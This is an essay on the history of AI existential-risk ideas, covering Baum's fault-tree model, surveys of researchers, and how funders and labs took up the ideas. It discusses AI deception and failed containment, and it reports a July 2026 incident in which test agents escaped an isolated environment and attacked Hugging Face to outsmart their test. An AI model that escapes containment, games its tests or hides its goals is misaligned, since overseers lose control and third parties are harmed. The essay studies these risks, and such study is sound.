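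GCRI was small even for this field. Its first listed donation was $8,400, and its largest listed grants were $250,000 each, in 2018 and 2019. Those were a small fraction of what Bostrom's institute received from Open Philanthropy. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for some of GCRI's early work on dangerous technologies, and in 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave it $100,000 to model the risk from superintelligence.

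In *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, Kumar (2016) quotes Baum on why he needed a model. "Computers have never taken over the world and killed everyone before," he said, so analysts cannot look up how often it happens, as they can with car accidents. He and his colleagues collected the scattered arguments and evidence and arranged them by the step each one addressed.

### How a fault tree works

An analyst building a fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards. Suppose a hospital loses all power only if both the mains supply and its generator fail. The generator fails if it has no fuel or will not start.

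Suppose also that the mains has a 20% chance of failing this year, and that on any given day there is a 2% chance that the generator has no fuel and a 3% chance that it will not start. Either fault stops the generator, so it fails about 5% of the time. A blackout requires both the mains and the generator to fail, so the analyst multiplies 20% by 5% and gets 1%. The tree also shows where to spend money. Halving the chance of an empty tank would cut the risk of a blackout by about a fifth, while halving the chance of a mains failure would cut it by half.

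Barrett and Baum's tree for superintelligence has six main conditions, and a catastrophe requires all of them:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. Somebody builds an AI that goes on improving itself.
3. People fail to contain it before it can dominate the world.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It does not develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing else, such as another AI, deters it from causing harm.

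The Uncertain Future had multiplied conditions in a similar way, but only up to the arrival of human-level AI.

### Bostrom against Goertzel

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the tree to compare Bostrom's views with those of Ben Goertzel, who had criticised *Superintelligence* in two articles. The two men disagreed about the third, fourth and fifth conditions.

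On containment, Goertzel doubted Bostrom's concern that a weak AI could hide bad goals until it was strong enough to take control. He wrote that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated", and expected the AI to reveal its bad goals before it learned to hide them, which would let people reprogram it or shut it down. Baum and colleagues called this the "sordid stumble".

Bostrom argued that it is easier to give an AI the goal of counting grains of sand than to give it anything like human values. Goertzel took up the researcher Kaj Sotala's reply that human values are harder to learn than most things, but AI systems keep getting better at learning complicated things. Baum and colleagues added that almost everybody has acceptable values but almost nobody could take over the world, so an AI might also find it easier to acquire good values than to take over the world. This is a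 weak argument, because people have similar brains and grow up among other people. Baum and colleagues conceded that an AI's thinking could be very different.

Bostrom expected an AI to keep the goals it had rather than improve them, but Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on a few universal values, such as joy, growth and choice. He admitted that these values might be abstract enough to permit things people would find abhorrent.

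Baum and colleagues then assigned each position a probability that the condition holds, and a weight for how much they believed each man:

| Condition | If Bostrom is right | If Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

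The combined value for containment, for example, is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.51. They set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 25%. With Bostrom's positions alone, the probability would be 51%, and with Goertzel's alone, 10%.

If a reader finds Bostrom more convincing about human values and swaps the two weights in the second row, the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.75. The risk is then 0.51 × 0.75 × 0.905, or about 35%. Swapping the weights in the third row instead lowers the risk to 15%.

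Swapping only the weights on containment raises the risk from 25% to just 29%. The dispute over whether a weak AI can deceive people is one of the most famous in the field, but it hardly affects this result. Baum and colleagues assumed that it would change the chance of containment by only ten percentage points, because containment also depends on other things, such as how fast the AI improves. Someone who thinks deception matters more can see which number to change. Baum's team gave Bostrom's view little weight because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near outwitting people with lies, so a reader today would need to reconsider that weight.

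The calculation also treats the three disagreements as separate. Giving both men equal weight on every condition produces a risk of 26%. But if one of them is right about everything and a reader has no idea which, the risk is halfway between 51% and 10%, or about 31%. The Uncertain Future had the same difficulty with inputs that depend on each other.

Baum and colleagues listed larger problems themselves. They thought the probability of the second condition was well below 1. If it were 0.2, the risk would fall from 25% to 5%. Both men might also be wrong, and allowing for other views could move the estimate to almost anything between 0 and 1. Baum's group had chosen the numbers with little effort, mainly as an illustration, and warned that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

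They nevertheless wrote that Bostrom and Goertzel would seem to agree that superintelligence is a major risk, since even 10% is very high. This claim is too strong, because neither man had supplied the numbers. Goertzel commented on a draft, but that doesn't mean 10% was his own estimate.

The paper is more useful on how strictly to confine an AI. Bostrom had suggested isolating even the scientists on a superintelligence project, apart from one carefully checked channel of communication. Goertzel wanted an open project because he thought an AI that dealt with many people would be less likely to develop strange goals. The tree shows how both could be partly right. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also give the AI fewer chances to learn what people value.

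In an example with invented numbers, confinement cuts the chance of failed containment from 0.51 to 0.4 but raises the chance of unsafe goals from 0.55 to 0.75, so the total risk rises from 25% to 27%. Confinement helps here only if the chance of unsafe goals stays below about 0.70. Developers might keep it that low by giving the confined AI a large collection of human decisions and moral arguments to learn from. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the two men's general disagreement about openness has narrowed to a question researchers could study.

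### The projects and the arguments about them

Philosophers had written a good deal about what "the first project" to build a superintelligence might do. Baum tried to identify the projects that existed. In his first survey, in 2017, he counted 45 AGI projects in 30 countries. In 2020 McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum counted 72 in 37 countries. They had also improved the method, so the increase does not measure how fast the field grew.

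The 2020 survey found three main groups. Some corporate projects worked on safety and gave benefiting humanity as their goal. Academic projects mostly wanted to advance knowledge and did no work on safety. Small private companies also did no safety work, and their goals varied. These are stated goals, and a company can easily claim to want to benefit humanity. But the survey showed that many of the people trying to build AGI had not taken up concerns about its safety.

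In 2018 Baum published three papers on how people argue about AI. In one of them, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, he considered whether companies might promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had promoted doubt about the harm of smoking. He thought most of the scepticism up to then was honest. The comparison with tobacco is limited because scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence. Companies can also profit from exaggerating how powerful their products will become.

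*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* drew on psychology and on research about climate misinformation. People often go on believing a false claim after someone corrects it, so Baum recommended putting more effort into stopping false claims from spreading. This is sensible when the facts are clear, such as when a newspaper misreports what a researcher wrote, but risky when they are uncertain. A year earlier, Baum had written that the probability of catastrophe might be almost anything, which leaves few claims about it that anyone could safely call misinformation.

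In the third paper, Baum proposed reconciling "presentists", who worry about the AI of today, with "futurists", who worry about superintelligence. He thought a more important division was between people who build AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists could both try to persuade more researchers to care about the effects of their work and support rules that cover all AI. The proposal was reasonable, but the two sides later became more divided.

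### Larger surveys

People had polled specialists about AI before Baum did. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists a 1972 poll by Donald Michie, whose respondents divided fairly evenly between estimates of twenty years, fifty years and longer. Polls became more frequent after 2009. In Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), a small, self-selected group gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* describes a two-question poll by Ben Goertzel and James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*. Nearly half of the poll's 60 respondents expected AGI before 2030.

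Müller and Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to address the sampling problem by surveying four groups in 2012 and 2013. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, people from AGI conferences and a group drawn from the hundred most cited AI researchers gave the same median date, 2040, for an even chance of a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. This suggests that AGI enthusiasts were not as unusual as critics supposed. But only 29% of the most cited researchers replied, compared with 65% of the AGI group, and those who found the subject silly may not have bothered to answer.

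Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues then turned to people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors they contacted in 2016 responded. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times:

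| Year asked | Respondents | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 at an AGI conference | AI passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2012–13 | 170 in four groups | Machines do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences | Same | 2059 or 2060 |
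| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | Same | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six | Same | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed people they had invited by mistake. The median answer for the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18%, because some people gave very high numbers. About half put the risk at 10% or more, and a quarter at 25% or more.

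Respondents were split on which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

In the latest survey, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. These answers are inconsistent, because machines that could do every task could also do every task in every job. Quoting only the 2042 date therefore leaves out a conflicting answer from the same survey. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap.

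A single forecast date from a survey depends on choices by the analysts. Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance within twenty years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each respondent's points and then combine the curves.

Researchers have also changed their minds quickly. They put a 50% chance 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away eight years later. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. People were right to update on surprising progress, but forecasts that move this much cannot have been very reliable. The sample also changed, from two conferences to six conferences and journals.

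It is still unclear which experts the surveys miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts thinks its latest survey included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Its *FAQ* says misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods, and the surveys are much better than a show of hands at a conference. But only a tenth of those invited in 2024 replied, and the rest might have answered differently.

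Researchers' ranking of their worries also depends on the question. After the 2023 survey, headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised them. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when answering in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* appears to describe the same survey. In it, the person who sorted the answers found them "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. The findings are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about false information. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents considered false information a substantial or extreme concern.

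Agreement is evidence only if people reach it independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models had probably picked up the number from published surveys. Human respondents may likewise repeat a figure from an earlier survey once newspapers have printed it.

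Other methods deal with some of these problems. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what others think. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one with 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But "catastrophe" included a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.

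The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes AI specialists and people with good forecasting records. It answers new questions every month. Some concern the next few years, such as how many American working hours will involve generative AI in 2030, so the organisers will be able to check who was right. That matters more than having another thousand respondents. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

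Surveys are good evidence that the worry has spread beyond a few mailing lists and that researchers disagree enormously. But they are a poor basis for putting the risk at 10% rather than 1% or 40%, because publishing a paper on machine learning does not make anyone an expert on whether people will keep control of future machines.

### Baum's recent work

Some of Baum's later papers are about whose values an AI should follow. In 2020 he argued that programmers would still have to make moral choices under proposals such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what humanity would want on reflection. They must decide in advance whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and different choices could lead to very different behaviour. In 2021 Andrea Owe and Baum argued that people who work on AI ethics should pay more attention to animals and other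 nonhumans.

Baum's *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* was published in *Risk Analysis* in April 2025. In 2017 he had analysed a hypothetical AI, but now he could compare real systems with the abilities that earlier writers thought an AI would need to take over the world. He concluded that the language models of the time fell well short. He saw some risk from later models, because experts disagreed about the limits of the technology and existing models had already surprised people. He recommended watching for warning signs and holding stricter measures in reserve until some appeared.

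This is more useful than asking for one overall probability, because people can check each ability as new systems arrive. It also means his verdict applies only to the models he examined. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test worked and outsmart it. They were not trying to take over the world, and people discovered what they had done, much as Goertzel would have expected. But by then containment, the third condition in Baum's tree, had already failed.

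## How the ideas reached donors, laboratories and governments

People who took the danger of superintelligence seriously helped start three of the leading AI companies: DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence connecting them to the earlier writers is sometimes e-mails and grant records, sometimes only the memories of the people involved, and sometimes only the fact that one event followed another.

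### The Singularity Summits and the first donors

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the Singularity Institute's best-known early donor. In early 2006 he offered to match other people's gifts, and that May he backed the first Singularity Summit, a one-day event at Stanford University. Kurzweil, Drexler, Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke, as did the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted Kurzweil's forecasts, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who did not want the singularity to happen. The institute held a Summit every year until 2012, alternating between New York and San Francisco from 2009. According to the institute's published list of donors, Thiel's foundation gave it about $1.6 million in all.

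Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, became one of the field's largest donors after reading Yudkowsky's work. Mara Hvistendahl reported in the *Guardian* in 2019 that Tallinn found *Staring into the Singularity* online in 2007, arranged to meet Yudkowsky in California, and went on to give the institute more than $600,000. The essay won him over even though Hanson had rebutted its calculation in 1998 and Yudkowsky had stopped defending that calculation as a forecast within hours.

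In 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to take up a professorship at Cambridge. Tallinn told him that in his gloomier moments he thought AI was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Price recounted the conversation in the *New York Times* in 2013. By then he and Tallinn had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Martin Rees, who in 2003 had placed Vinge on the visionary fringe.

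### How DeepMind met Thiel

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who were starting DeepMind in London, spoke at the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco. Legg had once worked for Ben Goertzel. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, describes Legg as an early LessWrong reader who gave talks about the risks of AI before he founded DeepMind. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered disease a close second.

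Legg and Hassabis needed money for DeepMind. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book about the company, as relayed in *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel's fund then supplied most of DeepMind's first £2 million. The programme shows that Legg and Hassabis were at the Summit, but historians' accounts of the introduction depend on what participants told journalists years later.

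According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he would not invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Fear of AI does not seem to have been his motive. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre judgment for 2012. But if Thiel was even roughly right, DeepMind could soon have found other investors, and the introduction gave it a head start of perhaps two years.

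DeepMind remained short of money and sold itself to Google in January 2014, reportedly for at least $400 million. Its founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. The ideas therefore affected a commercial contract, though only weakly, since Google never named the board's members.

### The famous readers of *Superintelligence*

Writers often list Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking together as readers whom Bostrom's book alarmed, though the dates fit this account best for Gates. In January 2015, six months after the book appeared, he told Reddit users that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned about superintelligence, and in March he recommended the book at a conference in China.

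Elon Musk was worried about AI before he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography traces his concern to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, after which Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. The book probably strengthened his concern. In August 2014 he recommended it to his millions of Twitter followers and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

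Hawking's first well-known warning about AI appeared in the *Independent* on 1 May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* came out, so it cannot have been a response to the published book. He wrote it with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The article still connects Hawking to the older writers, because it credits Good with the idea of machines that repeatedly improve their own design and Vinge with the word "singularity", and names Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes among the few groups working on the problem.

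The reader who most affected later events was Sam Altman, a future head of OpenAI who then ran Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky, a major funder; Muehlhauser, the director of Yudkowsky's institute; and, "especially", Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The post is very strong evidence that Altman had taken up these ideas.

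### Puerto Rico

Tegmark and Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute with three others in 2014. In January 2015 it held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, people from industry and the writers who had been warning about superintelligence. Afterwards many attendees signed an open letter that called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of other people also signed it.

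The letter was mild enough that a researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense could sign it. But a longer accompanying paper, by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute, discussed whether people could control machines that improved themselves. A second letter that July, against autonomous weapons, had little to do with superintelligence.

Within days of the conference, Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. University researchers could now get grants to work on a problem previously studied mostly at two small institutes. It is unknown how many would have worked on it anyway.

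### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is often said to have started with an argument at a party. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins with the three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015, where Larry Page, Google's chief executive, was a guest. Tegmark, who watched Page and Musk argue about AI, recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page called Musk a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds.

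Altman had already written to Musk on 25 May, so the party cannot have been the beginning. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The e-mail, which became public when Musk sued OpenAI, records the argument that led to the company. But Altman was writing to a rich man known to worry about AI and distrust Google, so we can't be sure that this argument was also his own main reason.

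OpenAI announced itself that December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Thiel and others. It later said it had received about $135 million in donations. The name came from a plan to share its research freely, which alarmed people who thought AI was dangerous. Within weeks Musk had received a critical essay by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had blogged on LessWrong. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The essay led them to state a limit on openness that the public announcement had left vague, but it did not change their plan.

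In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the agreement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first round of investment.

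| Year | Payment | Amount | Evidence of a link to the earlier ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Thiel to the Singularity Institute | $100,000 in matching funds | Document: the institute's appeal |
| 2010–11 | Thiel's fund to DeepMind | About £1.4 million | Testimony about the introduction |
| 2015 | Musk to the Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Document: the announcement |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | $30 million | Document: the grant write-up gives AI risk as the reason |
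| 2021 | Tallinn and others to Anthropic | $124 million | Testimony: Tallinn's interviews |
| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried and others to Anthropic | $580 million | Mostly sequence, plus his public support for effective altruism |

### Governments

The first attempts to reach politicians did not go well. In a letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories for a six-month halt in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major laboratory stopped. Musk, who signed, had set up a new AI company that same month. At a White House briefing on 30 March, people laughed when a Fox News reporter asked about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die.

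In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, also signed. Politicians found such warnings harder to ignore from the companies building AI than from philosophers.

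Lawmakers did not always understand the ideas that reached them. In a 2015 blog post, Altman repeated a claim from Bostrom's book about the threat to humanity's continued existence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal read Altman's sentence back to him, then suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs.

That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had broken codes. They declared that the most capable AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test new models.

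The ideas reached Washington partly through the careers of people such as Jason Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2019 he became the first director of a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, which Open Philanthropy had funded with $55 million. He then advised President Biden and in 2022 took over RAND, a research organisation that works for the government. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report their largest training runs.

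The posts and grants are on record, but RAND's part in drafting the executive order is known from *Politico*'s reporting. The order changed what companies had to do, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The charge of having started the race

The *New York Times* wrote in a December 2023 subheading, which ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023) reprinted, that the people most afraid of AI had decided they should be the ones to build it. The charge fits DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic well. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind to its first big investor. After Google bought DeepMind, Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google would not build transformative AI first. People who did not trust OpenAI to be careful enough then left to start Anthropic, which became its competitor.

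Ngo makes a more detailed case, based on what researchers did inside the companies. They were supposed to improve alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) faster than they improved the systems' general abilities, but he thinks they mostly did the opposite.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. Christiano, Amodei and others developed the method as a step towards supervising machines more capable than their supervisors. They tried it first on simple behaviour in toy environments, then on language models.

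Training language models on human feedback made them much easier to use. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) to those of an ordinary version with 175 billion. OpenAI used the same techniques in ChatGPT, which a researcher close to the work described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT was an earlier system that looked things up online, and several researchers had joined that project because they thought access to sources would make models more honest.

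Amodei also pushed to make the models larger. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values with, and he later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors, when a few dozen was still considered a lot. According to Ngo, he thought that safety research needed capable models and that OpenAI needed a lead over China. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company.

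At DeepMind, Hassabis had doubted that a machine could learn enough from text alone. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who arrived from OpenAI in 2019, argued that it could, because people had already put their knowledge of the world into words. He helped start DeepMind's first large language model and then led the training of a chatbot with human feedback, an approach Hassabis had thought too easy to work. In its first paper, Anthropic described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment", so its researchers had to build the assistant before they could align it.

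Researchers often justified such work by the danger of an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that would let someone make a sudden leap later. Suppose $100 billion is the most that anyone could spend on training one model. If the largest run so far has cost $1 billion, a newcomer could spend 100 times as much, but if it has cost $10 billion, they could spend only 10 times as much. Christiano used this reasoning to argue that spending more now makes later progress less abrupt.

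However, the limit rises as people spend money on AI, because that money pays for chip factories and data centres that allow somebody to spend more next time. Ngo adds that people applied the argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, always assuming that something else would hold progress back. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". Altman told him in person that faster progress would reduce the overhang in computing power. Ngo stopped believing this was sincere when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

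Ngo was present for some of these events and knows about others only from colleagues, and he usually says which. He admits that he joined OpenAI largely to be close to power and prestige, and that he once voted down a post critical of such companies because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. These admissions make him more credible than an outsider would be, at least about his own motives. But he also guesses at other people's motives, and a researcher may have sincerely believed an argument that also suited his career.

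### Would it have happened anyway?

The usual reply is that the technology did not depend on any of these people, since fear of superintelligence does not explain the research and investment behind it. In 2012 Hinton and two students built a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. That December, Google won an auction for their three-person company with a bid of $44 million. Facebook opened an AI laboratory a year later. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

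Even chatbots were being developed by companies other than OpenAI. Google described one called Meena in January 2020, but managers would not release it. Two of the engineers behind it left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Christiano has defended his own work similarly. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo answers by pointing to the small model that people preferred to the large one. That comparison shows how much the training improved the product, but not how long a company without the method would have needed to make one that people liked.

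The reply is weaker on timing. Hao found in *Empire of AI* that other companies did not put comparable sums into ever-larger language models until ChatGPT showed that people wanted them. After GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, the head of research at Google, urged his division to pool its computers to train one giant model, but its leaders did not act on this until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised even $1 billion for something so vague.

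So some companies would almost certainly have built powerful language models, but probably some years later. The length of the delay is a guess, and the extra time would have been valuable only if people had used it well. Many safety researchers believe they learned more from studying real models than from theorising beforehand. If they are right, some of that time would have been wasted. Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have great power.

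A less damning explanation than self-deception is that making AI more capable turned out to be easier than making it safe. Anyone who persuades clever people that a machine would be immensely powerful will also persuade some of them to build it. The same problem appears in Good's 1965 paper, where he warned about the ultraintelligent machine but also urged people to build one quickly.

### What the participants say now

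In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind raise money, and been "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent and may have exaggerated, but few people know more about how OpenAI began. Yudkowsky regards the founding of OpenAI as a disaster.

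Tallinn, who had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic hoping to influence them, told *Semafor* in April 2023 that he now doubted the strategy. He also signed the letter that asked for a pause. Anthropic still holds that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the front. Ngo objects that Amodei helped create the competition that Anthropic is now supposed to address, but he credits the company with holding back its chatbot Claude until after ChatGPT was released.

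In a comment on LessWrong's sister site GreaterWrong, Ngo wrote that AI companies had "heavily captured" the idea of AI safety, and that the most important lesson of the decade was how this happened. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an outside critique, follows the movement from debates among academics and "internet denizens" to real influence, and calls its strategy a failure.

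### Autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about that number on 9 September, he called it "not unreasonable".

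In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published on 7 October, Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher set off "political scrambling" by repeating what Bostrom wrote in 2014. He suggests that Coxon may have been the last straw for people already uneasy about the speed of change. He believes the AI industry imposed the whole story by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

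This account is wrong about where the idea came from. Good described the danger in 1959, and Yudkowsky had concluded that AI would be deadly by default years before DeepMind existed. Ball is more persuasive about why people listened in 2026. They listened to Anthropic employees as they never had to members of a mailing list, because they assumed that those who build the technology must know best. That assumption is no more reliable here than it was for the surveys of researchers.

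Ball also complains that reporters hardly looked into where such claims came from, and Hubinger's is a good example. Before he joined Anthropic, he was a researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long worked on this danger. His estimate may still be right, but it was not an industry insider's independent discovery. Hinton's agreement counts for more here because he spent most of his career outside these circles and changed his mind late. On *Newsnight*, though, he was endorsing Hubinger's figure rather than calculating his own.

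## Why AI's early advocates fared differently from nanotechnology's

When Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016, few researchers worked on them, and the funder wanted to know how young fields grow. Muehlhauser, who had left Yudkowsky's institute to work for Open Philanthropy, looked for lessons in the history of other fields. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he chose cases mainly because they resembled AI risk research and had good sources. Two of the fields, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, had hardly grown in decades. Cryonics practitioners had frozen only about 250 people since the 1960s.

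Muehlhauser suspected that advocates of nanotechnology and cryonics had damaged their own prospects. They wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and the publicity irritated chemists and cryobiologists, some of whom wrongly assumed that it had brought in a lot of money. The advocates were also dismissive of these scientists, whom they most needed to recruit. The scientists then shut them out. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists changed a society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue.

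He was very uncertain that the advocates' behaviour had made much difference, and wrote that doubts about whether the technologies could work might explain everything. He had also studied these two cases less thoroughly than his main one, bioethics. The two are not fully independent evidence, because some of the same people took part in both. Merkle, for instance, was a director of both the Foresight Institute and Alcor, the cryonics organisation, so a chemist who thought cryonics was quackery had a reason to distrust assemblers too.

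### The same mistakes in AI

AI's early advocates did much of what Muehlhauser warned against, but they later attracted far more money, researchers and official attention than Drexler's movement did. They fared better only in that sense, since Drexler's supporters never got the assemblers they wanted, and many of AI's advocates did not get the theory of safe AI they had wanted to have before anyone built powerful AI.

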